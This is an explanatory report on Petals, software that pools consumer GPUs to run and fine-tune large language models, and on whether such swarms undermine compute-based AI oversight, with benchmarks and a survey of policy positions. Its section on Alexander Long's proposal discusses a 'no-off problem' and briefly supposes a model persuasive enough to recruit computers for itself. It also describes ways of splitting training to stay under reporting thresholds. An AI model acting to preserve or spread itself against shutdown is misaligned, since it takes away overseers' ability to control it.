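# Petals and compute governance: what pooled consumer GPUs mean for oversight of AI

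## How Petals works and what compute governance depends on

Petals is open-source software that lets people pool their graphics cards over the internet to run and fine-tune language models too large for any one of their machines. It came out in 2022 under BigScience, the open research collaboration behind the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI by regulating or monitoring the computing power ("compute") it needs.

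Petals fits poorly with the assumptions behind compute governance, which expects AI to run on tens of thousands of specialized chips in one place, with a large power supply and a few owners whom a regulator can contact. A Petals network, or swarm, can consist of gaming cards in private homes and university labs on two continents, and no participant needs to own more than a small part of it. Most AI still fits the centralized description. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* that existing services rely primarily on centralized infrastructure and trusted operators. But Petals shows that a large model can run without either.

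How much that matters depends on what the scattered GPUs are used for. Petals can run inference, which means using a finished model to produce output. It can also do fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, often by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. It doesn't do pretraining, which means building a model from scratch on a very large body of text and has historically taken the most computation.

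### Splitting a model across many machines

A large language model is mostly a stack of similar layers called transformer blocks; BLOOM has 70. Text enters the model as lists of numbers, each block transforms those numbers in turn, and the final output gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Nearly all the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are in these blocks. A graphics card (GPU) can run a block quickly only if it holds that block's parameters in its own memory.

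Memory is the bottleneck. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so BLOOM's 176 billion parameters take 352 GB. A modest gaming card has 8 GB, so holding them all would take 44 cards. Speed is much less of a problem. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) note in *Petals* that a single consumer card such as the GeForce RTX 3070 is fast enough to run a full BLOOM step in under a second, if the model fitted in its memory. Storing the parameters at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the requirement to 22 cards, which also halves the number of hops between machines and leaves fewer machines to fail. Quality barely changed, with BLOOM averaging 70.1% on three standard tests at 16 bits and 70.3% at 8. A 2023 release added 4-bit storage, which cut memory use by roughly another 40%, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. These card counts cover the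 parameters alone, and a working server also needs memory for the sessions it is handling.

Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, describe the mature design. A server is a machine with a GPU that holds several consecutive blocks. A client is the user's machine, and it keeps only the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and back. For BLOOM that is under 3% of the model. A client needs about 12 GB of ordinary memory and, for simple text generation, no GPU at all. One computer can play both roles. Producing a token goes like this:

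1. The client looks up the embeddings for the text so far and sends them to the first server in a chain.
2. That server runs its blocks and passes the resulting numbers, the activations, to the next server, with a copy to the client.
3. The last server returns its output to the client, which computes the probabilities and picks a token.
4. The new token goes back in at step 1.

Once the session is under way, very little data travels. For a model the size of GPT-3, the activations for one token come to 24 KiB per hop. But a text of *t* tokens passing through *n* stages needs on the order of *n × t* rounds of communication, and each round must wait for the previous one to finish. High latency therefore slows the session far more than low bandwidth does.

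The client looks for the fastest chain of servers from the model's first block to its last. Servers measure and publish their own computing speed, and the client pings candidates to measure network delay. It then runs a shortest-path search over the swarm, using time as the distance. The search continues in the background so that the client can reroute quickly when a server goes offline.

Servers post their blocks and speeds to a distributed hash table, a lookup table stored in pieces across the participants rather than in a central directory. A new server reads the table and takes the consecutive blocks with the lowest throughput, because a chain can go no faster than its slowest stage. Formally, let *tᵢ* be the combined throughput of all servers holding block *i*, and suppose the new server has room for *K* blocks. It sorts the throughputs in each possible stretch *tᵢ, …, tᵢ₊ₖ₋₁* from smallest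 to largest, compares the sorted lists entry by entry starting with the smallest, and picks the stretch whose list comes lowest. If six blocks have throughputs of 30, 30, 10, 10, 30 and 30 tokens per second, a new server with room for two takes the third and fourth.

Volunteers also leave, sometimes all the holders of a block at once. Every server periodically rechecks the table and simulates the effect of switching blocks. It switches only if total throughput would rise by at least 20%, because each switch wipes the stored state of sessions in progress. Borzunov and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 206 participants, in which the number of active servers varied over the day from a low of 15–25 to a peak of 100–110. Throughput mostly stayed within 10–15% of the best achievable. When servers picked their blocks at random, at least one block was missing most of the time, so the swarm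 produced nothing.

Rebalancing repairs the swarm, but it does not recover a user's session when a server fails partway through generating text. Petals keeps two caches for that purpose. To process a new token, each block needs intermediate results (attention keys and values) from all the earlier tokens. Each server stores these for its own blocks, and they are lost if it fails. The client keeps a record of everything it has sent to each stage. When a server fails, the client finds a replacement and sends it that record in one batch. The replacement rebuilds the missing results, and the session continues from where it stopped.

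A test of Petals' failure recovery ran a smaller, 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four older gaming cards, with failures injected at random. With no failures, the ordinary method, which restarts from scratch after a failure, was faster, at 15.5 steps per second against 10.7 for Petals on 1,024-token texts. When one transmission in a thousand failed, the ordinary method slowed to 0.48 steps per second and Petals to 7.76. When one in a hundred failed, the ordinary method did not finish within an hour, while Petals ran at 2.17 steps per second. All four cards were in one computer, so the test measured the recovery procedure but not performance over the internet.

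### Fine-tuning, and why it stops there

Retraining all of BLOOM's parameters with a standard optimizer would take almost 3 TB of GPU memory. Petals instead uses parameter-efficient methods, which freeze the original model and train a small add-on. One add-on is a "soft prompt", a few trainable vectors placed in front of the user's text. Another is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the existing layers.

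The add-on belongs to the client. For each batch of examples, the client sends its data and soft prompt through the chain of servers and compares the result with the right answers. It then runs the chain in reverse, and each server calculates how the error depends on the inputs to its blocks and passes those gradients back. The client uses them to update its add-on. The servers never change their layers, so many clients can train different things on the same servers at once without interfering with one another. Failures are also easier to handle than in inference, since the client just repeats the pass. On three A100s (data-center GPUs) linked at 1 Gbit/s, tuning a soft prompt for BLOOM with batches of 32 ran at about 273 tokens per second in the forward pass and 83 in the backward pass.

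This division of labor prevents Petals from pretraining models. Pretraining repeatedly changes every parameter, and all the machines holding copies of a block must make the same changes. Petals has no procedure for that. Borzunov and colleagues raised the idea of eventually updating the main model, with servers offering the new version as a new group of layers, but left it to future work. Petals therefore adapts and runs models that someone else has already trained and released, and a swarm can't offer a model more capable than the best one whose weights its members can obtain.

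### How fast it runs

The benchmarks compare Petals with offloading, the usual way to run a model too large for the GPU on one machine. Offloading keeps the parameters in ordinary memory and copies them onto the GPU a few layers at a time, repeating the process for every token. The table gives speeds from Borzunov and colleagues for 128-token texts, where one step yields one token.

| Model and servers | Network | Petals, steps per second | Offloading, steps per second |
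|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (176B), 14 mixed servers | Real internet, Europe and North America | 0.83 | 0.18 (theoretical best) |
| BLOOM, 10 RTX 3090 cards | Simulated, 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms delay | 1.65 | 0.043 |
| BLOOM, the same cards, 10 users at once | Simulated, 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms delay | 0.34 each | 0.043 |
| Llama 2 (70B), 3 T4 cards | Simulated, 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms delay | 2.29 | 0.139 |
| Llama 2, the same cards | Simulated, 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms delay | 1.57 | 0.139 |

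The first row is closest to what volunteers would get. The 14 servers belonged to individuals and university labs, held a mixture of gaming and workstation cards, and had connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s. Four were behind firewalls. A speed of 0.83 steps per second is one token every 1.2 seconds, which is slow for reading along but usable. The offloading figure beside it is a calculated best case. Moving 176 GB of parameters over a 256 Gbit/s link takes 5.5 seconds, which gives 0.18 tokens per second even with an infinitely fast GPU. When the team measured offloading on an A100, they got about 0.05 tokens per second.

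The Llama 2 result calls for more caution because the test used only three T4s, which are data-center cards, on a simulated fast network. With a more realistic delay, the speed fell by about a third but was still eleven times that of offloading.

Petals' speed advantage over offloading is also limited to interactive use. When the 14 real servers processed 64 texts in parallel, they reached 179 tokens per second, against a theoretical 170 for offloading on a single GPU. Offloading transfers each set of parameters once for the whole batch, which spreads the transfer time over all the texts. Someone who has many documents to process and can wait for the results therefore gains little from a swarm.

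The public swarm ran newer models faster than the speed in the first row. It reached up to 5–6 tokens per second for Llama 2 (70B) and about 2 for the chat version of Falcon 180B, according to 2023 release notes on Ecosyste.ms. These are the project's own figures for a live service and were not measured under controlled conditions.

### Limits, and whether anyone still uses it

The developers acknowledge that Petals has weaknesses, the worst of which is privacy. The servers holding the first blocks can reconstruct the user's text from the data they receive, so anyone with sensitive data should use only servers they trust or set up a private swarm. Borzunov and colleagues point to cryptographic methods and privacy-preserving hardware as possible future remedies.

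Servers can also return wrong results, through a fault or on purpose. The 2023 paper proposes validators that would send test requests disguised as normal traffic and ban servers that answer incorrectly. A client can also run the same request through several separate chains and compare the answers, but this takes several times as much computation, and neither method guarantees a correct output.

People can use Petals without contributing GPUs, but Yandex Research's *Petals* states that a volunteer platform works only if there are enough GPUs to handle the requests. The developers suggested reward points that contributors could spend on priority access. The Petals page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, instead offers to show a name or link on the swarm's public monitor for contributors who host at least ten blocks.

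Development of Petals has largely stopped. RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals* dates the last release on the code-hosting site GitHub, version 2.2.0, to 6 September 2023, and in November 2026 PyPI still listed a minor revision of that version as current. Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to 7 September 2024, by which time the instructions covered Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

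It is unknown whether the public swarm still runs in 2026. The last dated evidence of a Petals pool open to volunteers is weak. It is a summary by Best of AI, dated 23 December 2024, of documentation in which Kalavai, a platform for pooling computers, invited people to join a Petals pool through a free account. More recent work has moved toward institutions. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, aims to serve models on computing clusters that institutions already control.

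The design of Petals matters more for oversight than its public swarm does, because the code is under the permissive MIT license and any group can follow the published guide to set up a private swarm without asking for permission.

### Why compute looked governable

The argument for overseeing AI through its hardware predates Petals' decline and does not depend on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the ingredients of a modern AI system: data, algorithms, compute and the people who combine them. Data, algorithms and finished models can be copied at almost no cost, but chips cannot. The paper names four properties of compute that follow from this difference or add to it, and a swarm of privately owned GPUs weakens them to different degrees.

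Large-scale compute is detectable. A supercomputer of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, like one that Amazon had announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. It needs a building, permits and a grid connection, and most such buildings show up in satellite images, though Sastry and colleagues concede that the images do not show what is running inside. A gaming card in a spare room gives an outside observer no comparable signs. The public Petals swarm was still fairly visible, because its servers announced their blocks and speeds in a table anyone could read. The table listed a network identifier for each server, and a name only if the contributor added one.

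Compute is also excludable: whoever physically holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. Nobody can withdraw model weights like this once they are on the internet. In a swarm, each owner can still unplug their own card, but no single owner can stop the others from using the rest. The swarm rebalances when a volunteer disconnects, and it would do so just as well if an authority seized a machine, as long as the remaining cards could hold the whole model.

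Compute is also quantifiable, whereas talent is very hard to measure. A regulator can count chips, look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, and express the work that went into training a model as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A swarm's hardware is measurable too, but it is spread over many owners, and the servers themselves report the speeds in the Petals table.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chipmaking relies on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design. There are also relatively few chips to oversee, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022. Gaming cards come from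 few designers too, but they have millions of buyers. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer-scale hardware out of compute governance, mainly to protect privacy and ordinary use.

Sastry and colleagues focus mostly on the development of models, for a reason that bears directly on Petals. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so it is extremely difficult to find every computer running one. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware in one place for a long time, so a regulator that wants to act before a dangerous model spreads has the best chance of detecting it during training.

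Most proposals for using this leverage rely on a few tools. One is chip tracking, which means recording who owns AI chips and where they are. In the registry that Sastry and colleagues describe, producers and resellers would report each transfer of a cutting-edge chip, and auditors could check the ledger for missing chips. Other versions would build a location check into the chip itself.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, such as notifying the government or sharing safety tests. Computation is a rough stand-in for capability, and it is a practical one because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

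Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a term borrowed from banking, require cloud providers to verify who rents their computing power and, in some proposals, to report very large uses. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, so the provider is often the only party besides the developer that knows a large training run is under way. Providers already track each customer's hours for billing.

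## Three views of what decentralized computing means for oversight

Chip tracking, compute thresholds and customer checks all depend on regulators being able to find whoever owns or rents out the hardware. People who have written about pooled computing disagree about how well regulators will be able to do this. Some think oversight through compute is already weakening. Others think it still works, because so few companies own enough chips to build a leading model. A third group thinks decentralization does no harm, or even makes AI safer.

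Part of the disagreement is over terminology. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose calling training "distributed" when one organization coordinates it across several distant sites, and "decentralized" when a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, so it counts as distributed. Kryś and colleagues' example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained on contributors' GPUs on different continents. Many writers use "decentralized" for both, so an argument that seems to be about home computers is sometimes about one company's data centers.

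### Oversight through compute is eroding

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most direct policy comment on Petals in *Import AI 354*, a December 2023 issue of his newsletter. He wrote that most AI policy assumes centralization, with developers training models on massive supercomputers and big, densely networked groups of computers serving them to users. Petals shows that the assumption about serving "could be false", since a mix of machines on ordinary, unreliable connections can serve a model, but it has no bearing on training. Because Petals also handles fine-tuning, Clark expected that adapting models would become more decentralized and therefore harder to control. He wrote that this would mean "a lot more agency for a lot more people" than some in AI policy were planning for, and he didn't treat it as simply bad news.

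By April 2025 Clark had extended the argument to training. Prime Intellect had begun training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 18 contributors in America, Australia and Northern Europe. Clark wrote in Import AI that if such models turned out to be good and made money, loose federations of organizations could join the handful of companies that policymakers now watch. He predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by the end of that year, and he was close. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, 2026) described a 72-billion-parameter model in March 2026. Participants could join without prior approval, but they were not hobbyists. About 20 peers took part, each with eight B200 data-center GPUs, according to *ImportAI 449*.

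Policy writer Dean Ball focuses more on the rules than on the hardware. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he argues that a compute threshold fails in one of two ways. If it stays fixed, it covers more and more small companies as computation gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise it to spare those companies, they miss the models that matter, because developers keep getting more capability out of less computation. Ball gives the example of models with 8 billion parameters that matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. OpenAI's o1 models added another problem because they improved by reasoning for longer during use, which a threshold on training computation doesn't count.

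Ball thinks training across many sites makes this worse, because a developer can divide the work so that no single facility handles a reportable amount. He uses "decentralized" to mean one developer using several data centers. He doubts that training will ever resemble Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein simulations, and he grants that nobody knew whether a run could be split across data centers with different owners. He advises governments to assume that they don't control AI and to build institutions that can cope with it. He warns that trying to control it could drive development out of sight, much as happened in the war on drugs.

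Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, objects to treating AI as a separate thing to govern. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that what people call AI is a product of computing devices, networks, data and software working together around the world. Governing it therefore requires control over chip production, cloud providers, data, the internet and software all at once, and no state has authority over all of them. Petals illustrates his point. A swarm consists of ordinary graphics cards, home internet connections, free software and a model that anyone can download, and a government trying to prevent swarms would have to police at least one of these.

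Mueller's Internet Governance Project (IGP) applied the argument to Anthropic's June 2026 proposal that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. IGP's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) objects that a pause would require every government and computer firm to comply, though each would have a strong incentive to defect. It would also require states to let rivals inspect their most advanced hardware. A pause that worked, the paper argues, would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". IGP accepts that research on verification might help, but thinks the real obstacle is getting rival states to commit.

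The best reply to all three is that compute governance was never meant to cover everything. Sastry and colleagues would leave consumer hardware out, and they accept, in a passage quoted in insideHPC's *AI Governance Proposal* (2024), that small-scale uses with major risks, such as specialized military AI, probably need other approaches. If the purpose is to learn who is training the next frontier model, it doesn't matter much that volunteers can run an old one. Ball's objection to thresholds is partly to fixed numbers, and he notes that later drafts of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, added a test based on the cost of training. Mueller's point about rival states is harder to answer, but it applies much more to a worldwide pause than to a reporting duty on a few domestic companies. However, compute governance limited in this way could not claim to oversee how people run and adapt models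 after release, which is the part of the problem that Clark raised.

### Few companies own enough chips

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, think fears about training across many sites are overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that who owns the chips matters much more than where the chips are. Only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even by combining several locations. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up, and cloud companies' usage records would show who else is renting chips on a large scale.

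Secrecy would also be difficult. Each of the smaller sites would still be large, and connecting them would require huge amounts of fiber-optic cable, so the construction would be easy to notice. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who said Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to link its data centers. Frontier models will probably also need about ten times more training computation, which makes it harder for anyone outside the dozen to catch up. Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI considers frontier training on a network of home computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable.

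Transformer itself acknowledges that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, needs fewer exchanges between chips than pretraining does. If it accounts for more of the work of building a model, developers will depend less on giant sites and new cables, and regulators will lose some of the signs they look for. Erdil stressed how uncertain this was. Even so, reducing communication between chips doesn't give anyone more chips, so it weakens the argument about ownership less than the argument about visible construction.

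A more serious limitation is that a list of frontier developers will never include the owners of a few dozen gaming cards, who can still run a large model once its developer publishes the weights. If Ball is right about how fast small models catch up, today's frontier abilities will reach cheap hardware within a couple of years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) makes this case in general terms. It describes small, hidden, augmented, decentralized and open-weight models as connected routes by which AI spreads beyond regulators' view, and concludes that governance shouldn't focus on compute alone. All of this is consistent with Heim and Pilz's claim, which is about who can build the most capable models first.

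### Decentralization does no harm, or makes AI safer

Borzunov and colleagues, who developed Petals, made a modest version of this argument. They foresaw no direct negative impacts from their work because the models that Petals served were already publicly available. Anyone able to rent a few data-center GPUs could already run BLOOM or Llama 2, and anyone patient enough could run them by offloading, so a dangerous user would gain little from a swarm.

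But the same paper gives the reason to doubt this. Borzunov and colleagues built Petals because the hardware requirements of large models were "making them inaccessible to most researchers", and software that removes that barrier for researchers removes it for everyone else. That seems unlikely to do much harm with a model like BLOOM. It may not be true of more capable models, and the same software works for any supported model whose weights are public, so someone would have to judge the harm again for each release.

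Alexander Long goes further and argues that decentralization reduces risk. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he proposes a kind of network that doesn't exist yet, in which many parties would train a model together and each would receive partial ownership in proportion to the computation they contribute. The model would stay split among them, and no one could assemble a usable copy for less than the cost of training it again.

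Long expects the payments to make such networks very large. Folding@home, whose volunteers were unpaid, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion operations per second) in 2020. Meta planned to own chips capable of roughly 350 exaFLOPS by the end of 2024. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, around 70 times what Meta's chips would use. Money can therefore attract a lot of hardware, but the same amount may not be available for AI, since Bitcoin mining, as Long notes, involves no floating-point arithmetic.

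He gives several reasons why a network like this would be safer than a company:

- Developers would have less reason to race, because pooling their computers would get them a better model than competing would.
- Smaller countries and individuals could own a share of a leading model and have a say in its design. Today they can only use what others build.
- Users would know the training data and methods, which companies keep secret, so it would be harder for anyone to plant hidden behavior in the model.
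- Nobody could strip out the safeguards alone. With open weights, one person can retrain a model for harmful purposes, but here the change would need the agreement of many participants.

Long also warns that his proposal creates a "no-off problem", which he considers the most significant risk in the long term. A small number of people can cut the power to a company's servers, but a collectively run model keeps working as long as the machines still online can hold all of it, so stopping it requires nearly everyone to withdraw at about the same time. Owners who earn money from the model will be reluctant to leave, and newcomers will be tempted to replace those who do. Long also considers a model persuasive enough to recruit more computers for itself. Outsiders might wreck a training run by joining it and contributing bad updates, but this would work less well as the network got better at checking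 contributions. If that stopped working, he writes, physically disrupting communications might be the only option left.

Long has a commercial interest in this argument. He works for Pluralis Research, a decentralized training startup that had raised $7.6 million according to Kryś and colleagues. The feature that is supposed to prevent misuse would also make ownership shares worth buying. If participants could copy the finished model, they could run it more cheaply elsewhere and the shares would lose their value. The argument may still be right, but much of it depends on technology that nobody has built. Long acknowledges that no system yet combines all the properties that large-scale decentralized training needs, and that there is no effective way to prove that participants did frontier-scale work correctly. He also overstates the benefits of openness. Public training data would help people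 investigate a model, but the model could still learn behavior from it that nobody expected.

Little of this safety case applies to Petals. A swarm serves models whose weights are already public, and any client can train an add-on without asking the other participants. The no-off problem applies in a milder form, because the volunteers have no income to lose by leaving. Closing the swarm would achieve little, because people could still download the weights.

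### Between the three positions

Kryś and colleagues agree with part of each view. They expect decentralized training to help spread advanced capabilities, particularly if companies that now publish their weights stop doing so. The approach is best suited to further training of an existing model, because its techniques work well over slow connections. By mid-2025, the leading startups had raised about $145 million, but no training system was fully decentralized, and the models trained this way performed worse than others of similar size.

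Kryś and colleagues' argument about shutting models down is the one most relevant to Petals. They don't think that publishing a model's weights is enough to give everyone access to its abilities, because running a model on a large scale still takes specialized chips, which are too expensive for most people and are mostly in centralized clusters. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model could therefore go to the owners of those clusters. A network with no central point of control could take that option away. Petals is a working example of much of this design, but it runs BLOOM at only about one token per second, which is far too slow for large-scale use. That speed offers some reassurance about mass misuse, but less about a user who needs only one copy.

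Kryś and colleagues agree with Heim and Pilz on chip export controls. They expect the controls to remain relevant for the foreseeable future because new training methods change how developers can connect their chips but still require chips, and because the largest companies can adopt any useful technique that a decentralized project invents. They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall. They write that if it stays well behind the frontier and defenses improve, governments may not need to intervene, and it would have benefits such as less concentrated power and training on private data that never leaves its owner.

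### Most of the debate is about training

Governance researchers have written much less about running models on pooled hardware than about training them. Kryś and colleagues give inference a short passage and don't discuss Petals. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could avoid oversight by spreading frontier-scale training over scattered hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main threats to compute-based governance, and the one closest to Petals is distributed training. Long mentions Petals only in a review of related work, as a project for "collaborative inference only". *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception, because it considers how to monitor AI agents in decentralized as well as centralized deployments.

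This emphasis is reasonable because regulators have their best chance to act during training. But it means the best-developed arguments on every side concern something Petals can't do. They also apply less to models like o1, which get some of their ability from extra computation while they run.

The remaining dispute is partly factual. Clark's worry depends on how capable a model volunteers can run on pooled hardware, how far they can adapt it, and whether they could ever train a competitive one themselves. Heim and Pilz's confidence depends on how much controls can still cover once a developer spreads its chips over many sites, or once the chips belong to people who don't appear in any registry or cloud provider's records.

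## What pooled consumer GPUs can run, adapt and train

Measurements show that volunteers can run a very large model on gaming cards, but so slowly that most people would choose another way. Volunteers can also adapt such a model, within limits. Training a competitive model from scratch still takes data-center hardware, even when the work is split among strangers on different continents.

### Running a trillion-parameter model

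According to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. At 4 bits each, the model's trillion parameters take up 500 GB, which requires at least 21 gaming cards with 24 GB of memory each. But Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, lists a 4-bit file of 605 GB in its guide *Mistral Large 4* and recommends 630 GB of memory in total, or 27 cards.

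Petals' code was last changed two years before this model came out, so someone would first have to add support for it. BLOOM ran at 0.83 tokens per second on 14 real servers, which gives a rough idea of the speed to expect. At that rate, 10,000 tokens take about 3.3 hours and a million take about 14 days.

Large 4 could run faster or slower than this borrowed speed. BLOOM uses all 176 billion of its parameters for every token. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it needs less arithmetic per token because it uses only some of its parameters each time, about 49 billion according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). But its chain of machines would probably be longer, and every machine adds delay. When Borzunov and colleagues raised the round-trip delay between twelve simulated servers from under 5 milliseconds to 100, the time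 for each step of BLOOM rose from 0.81 seconds to 1.75, or about 0.08 seconds per server. At the same rate, 27 servers would add about two seconds to every token. Volunteers with several cards in one computer would shorten the chain.

Newer tests don't show a large improvement in speed for a single user. In *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025), Petals averaged 3.8 to 6.7 seconds per token when serving BLOOM to a stream of 100 requests over two modeled networks. These averages include the wait for the first token, so they would be somewhat lower for longer texts.

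*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of Petals' slowness to its scheduling, since each server picks its own blocks and nothing plans the swarm as a whole. The Parallax system, from the startup Gradient, splits each copy of a model over as few machines as possible and keeps each chain of machines within one region. It handled up to 3.6 times as many requests per second as HexGen, an earlier system for mixed GPUs, and 1.58 times as many on average. But the test ran a 32-billion-parameter model on seven machines in data centers about 10 milliseconds apart. At 4 bits, a model of that size fits on one good gaming card, so the result is weak evidence about running a trillion-parameter model spread over people's homes.

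Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, ran Petals on three RTX 5090 gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Data transfers between the sites took 56.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for transfers when the same job ran in a data center. Their extension of Petals, BloomBee, splits a batch of texts into parts so that a GPU can work on one part while another is in transit, and compresses the data without loss. On a simulated 20 Mbit/s connection, BloomBee generated 67 tokens per second on three cards with a 30-billion-parameter model, 1.76 times as many as Petals. That total covered 32 texts, so each one grew by only about two tokens per second.

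Chen and colleagues aim at offline jobs, such as processing a large set of documents, because delay matters much less when the servers can alternate between many texts. A single text still needs a full trip through the chain for every token, and a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers. An agent repeats this many times and must wait for the result of each action before planning the next.

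Mistral reports that leading coding agents use millions of tokens per task on one industry benchmark. Much of that is probably text the model reads, which servers can process in parallel. But generating even 100,000 of those tokens would take 33 hours at BLOOM's speed.

Speculative decoding is a standard way to reduce the number of network trips. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once. Chen and colleagues found that this helped on data-center connections. On slower connections, sending the extra tokens for a whole batch took more time than the avoided trips saved, so BloomBee switched it off.

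Clark was therefore right that serving a large model doesn't require a data center. For now, this is mostly useful to people who have bulk jobs or don't mind waiting a long time.

### What pooling adds to the alternatives

Someone who wants to use Large 4 has other options, and most of them are easier than organizing 27 gaming cards.

| Way to run Large 4 | Hardware | Cost | Who else could see the text |
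|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm, 4-bit version | 27 cards of 24 GB | Members' cards and electricity | Members whose servers hold the first blocks |
| One desktop computer, 1-bit version | 256 GB of memory | Price of the computer | Nobody |
| Rented GPUs, 4-bit version | 20 RTX 5090 cards | About $11 an hour | Possibly the cloud provider |
| Mistral's own service | None | $0.70 per million tokens read, $2.10 per million generated | Mistral |

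The rental estimate uses Chen and colleagues' price of $0.56 per card per hour, and the last row comes from Mistral's documentation. Mistral charges $2.10 for the million tokens that would take a swarm two weeks. If each of the 27 cards drew only 50 watts on average, the swarm would use about 450 kilowatt-hours in that time, which would cost far more than $2.10 in most places. The swarm could, however, serve other users at the same time.

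Pooling looks expensive even for bulk work. In BloomBee's cheapest setup on the 20 Mbit/s connection, GPU rental cost roughly $6.60 per million tokens. That is three times Mistral's price, and BloomBee was running a model with about a thirtieth as many parameters as Mistral's. Costs would be lower for volunteers who already own idle cards, since they don't pay rent.

The desktop option most weakens the case that swarms are the main gap in oversight. Unsloth compressed Large 4 to 233 GB, which fits on a single Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory. The compressed version's most likely next token matched the original's 90.6% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the 4-bit version. Small differences can add up over a long task, but a user who accepts them can run the model without a swarm, a cloud account or other people.

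A swarm's benefit is limited to letting people who can't afford enough memory run a more accurate copy of a model, with no company able to refuse them or close their account. They have to trust the other members with their text, so a user trying to avoid attention might prefer the desktop.

The value of a swarm also depends on how good open-weight models are. Between January and late May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

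Models that fit on one gaming card are further behind the frontier, but not by much. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

The difference between the two 2025 gaps is a rough measure of the benefit of pooling. Someone who joined a swarm to run the best open model, instead of one that fits on a single card, would have gained roughly three to nine months of AI progress. This supports Ball's claim that abilities reach cheap hardware quickly. It also means that shutting down every swarm would delay most users by less than a year.

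### Adapting a model

Fine-tuning takes less memory and computation than pretraining. A standard optimizer needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or almost 3 TB for BLOOM, because it stores the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and two running averages of past corrections. If the original parameters stay frozen and only an adapter is trained, only the adapter needs the stored corrections and averages. A common type of adapter represents the change to a large square table of parameters as the product of two thin tables. For a table 12,288 numbers wide, as in GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million values, while two tables of 12,288 by 16 have about 393,000 in total, or 0.26% as many.

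Fine-tuning also uses much less text than pretraining. According to Lidin, the Covenant-72B team pretrained their model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it into a chat model using 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% as many.

Petals is too slow for even that. At the speeds its developers measured for tuning a soft prompt on three A100s, one pass over 10 million tokens would take just under two days, and 14.8 billion tokens would take more than seven years. A small group can teach a large model a specialized task or a style in this way, but can't repeat the whole process by which a company turns a raw model into a polished assistant.

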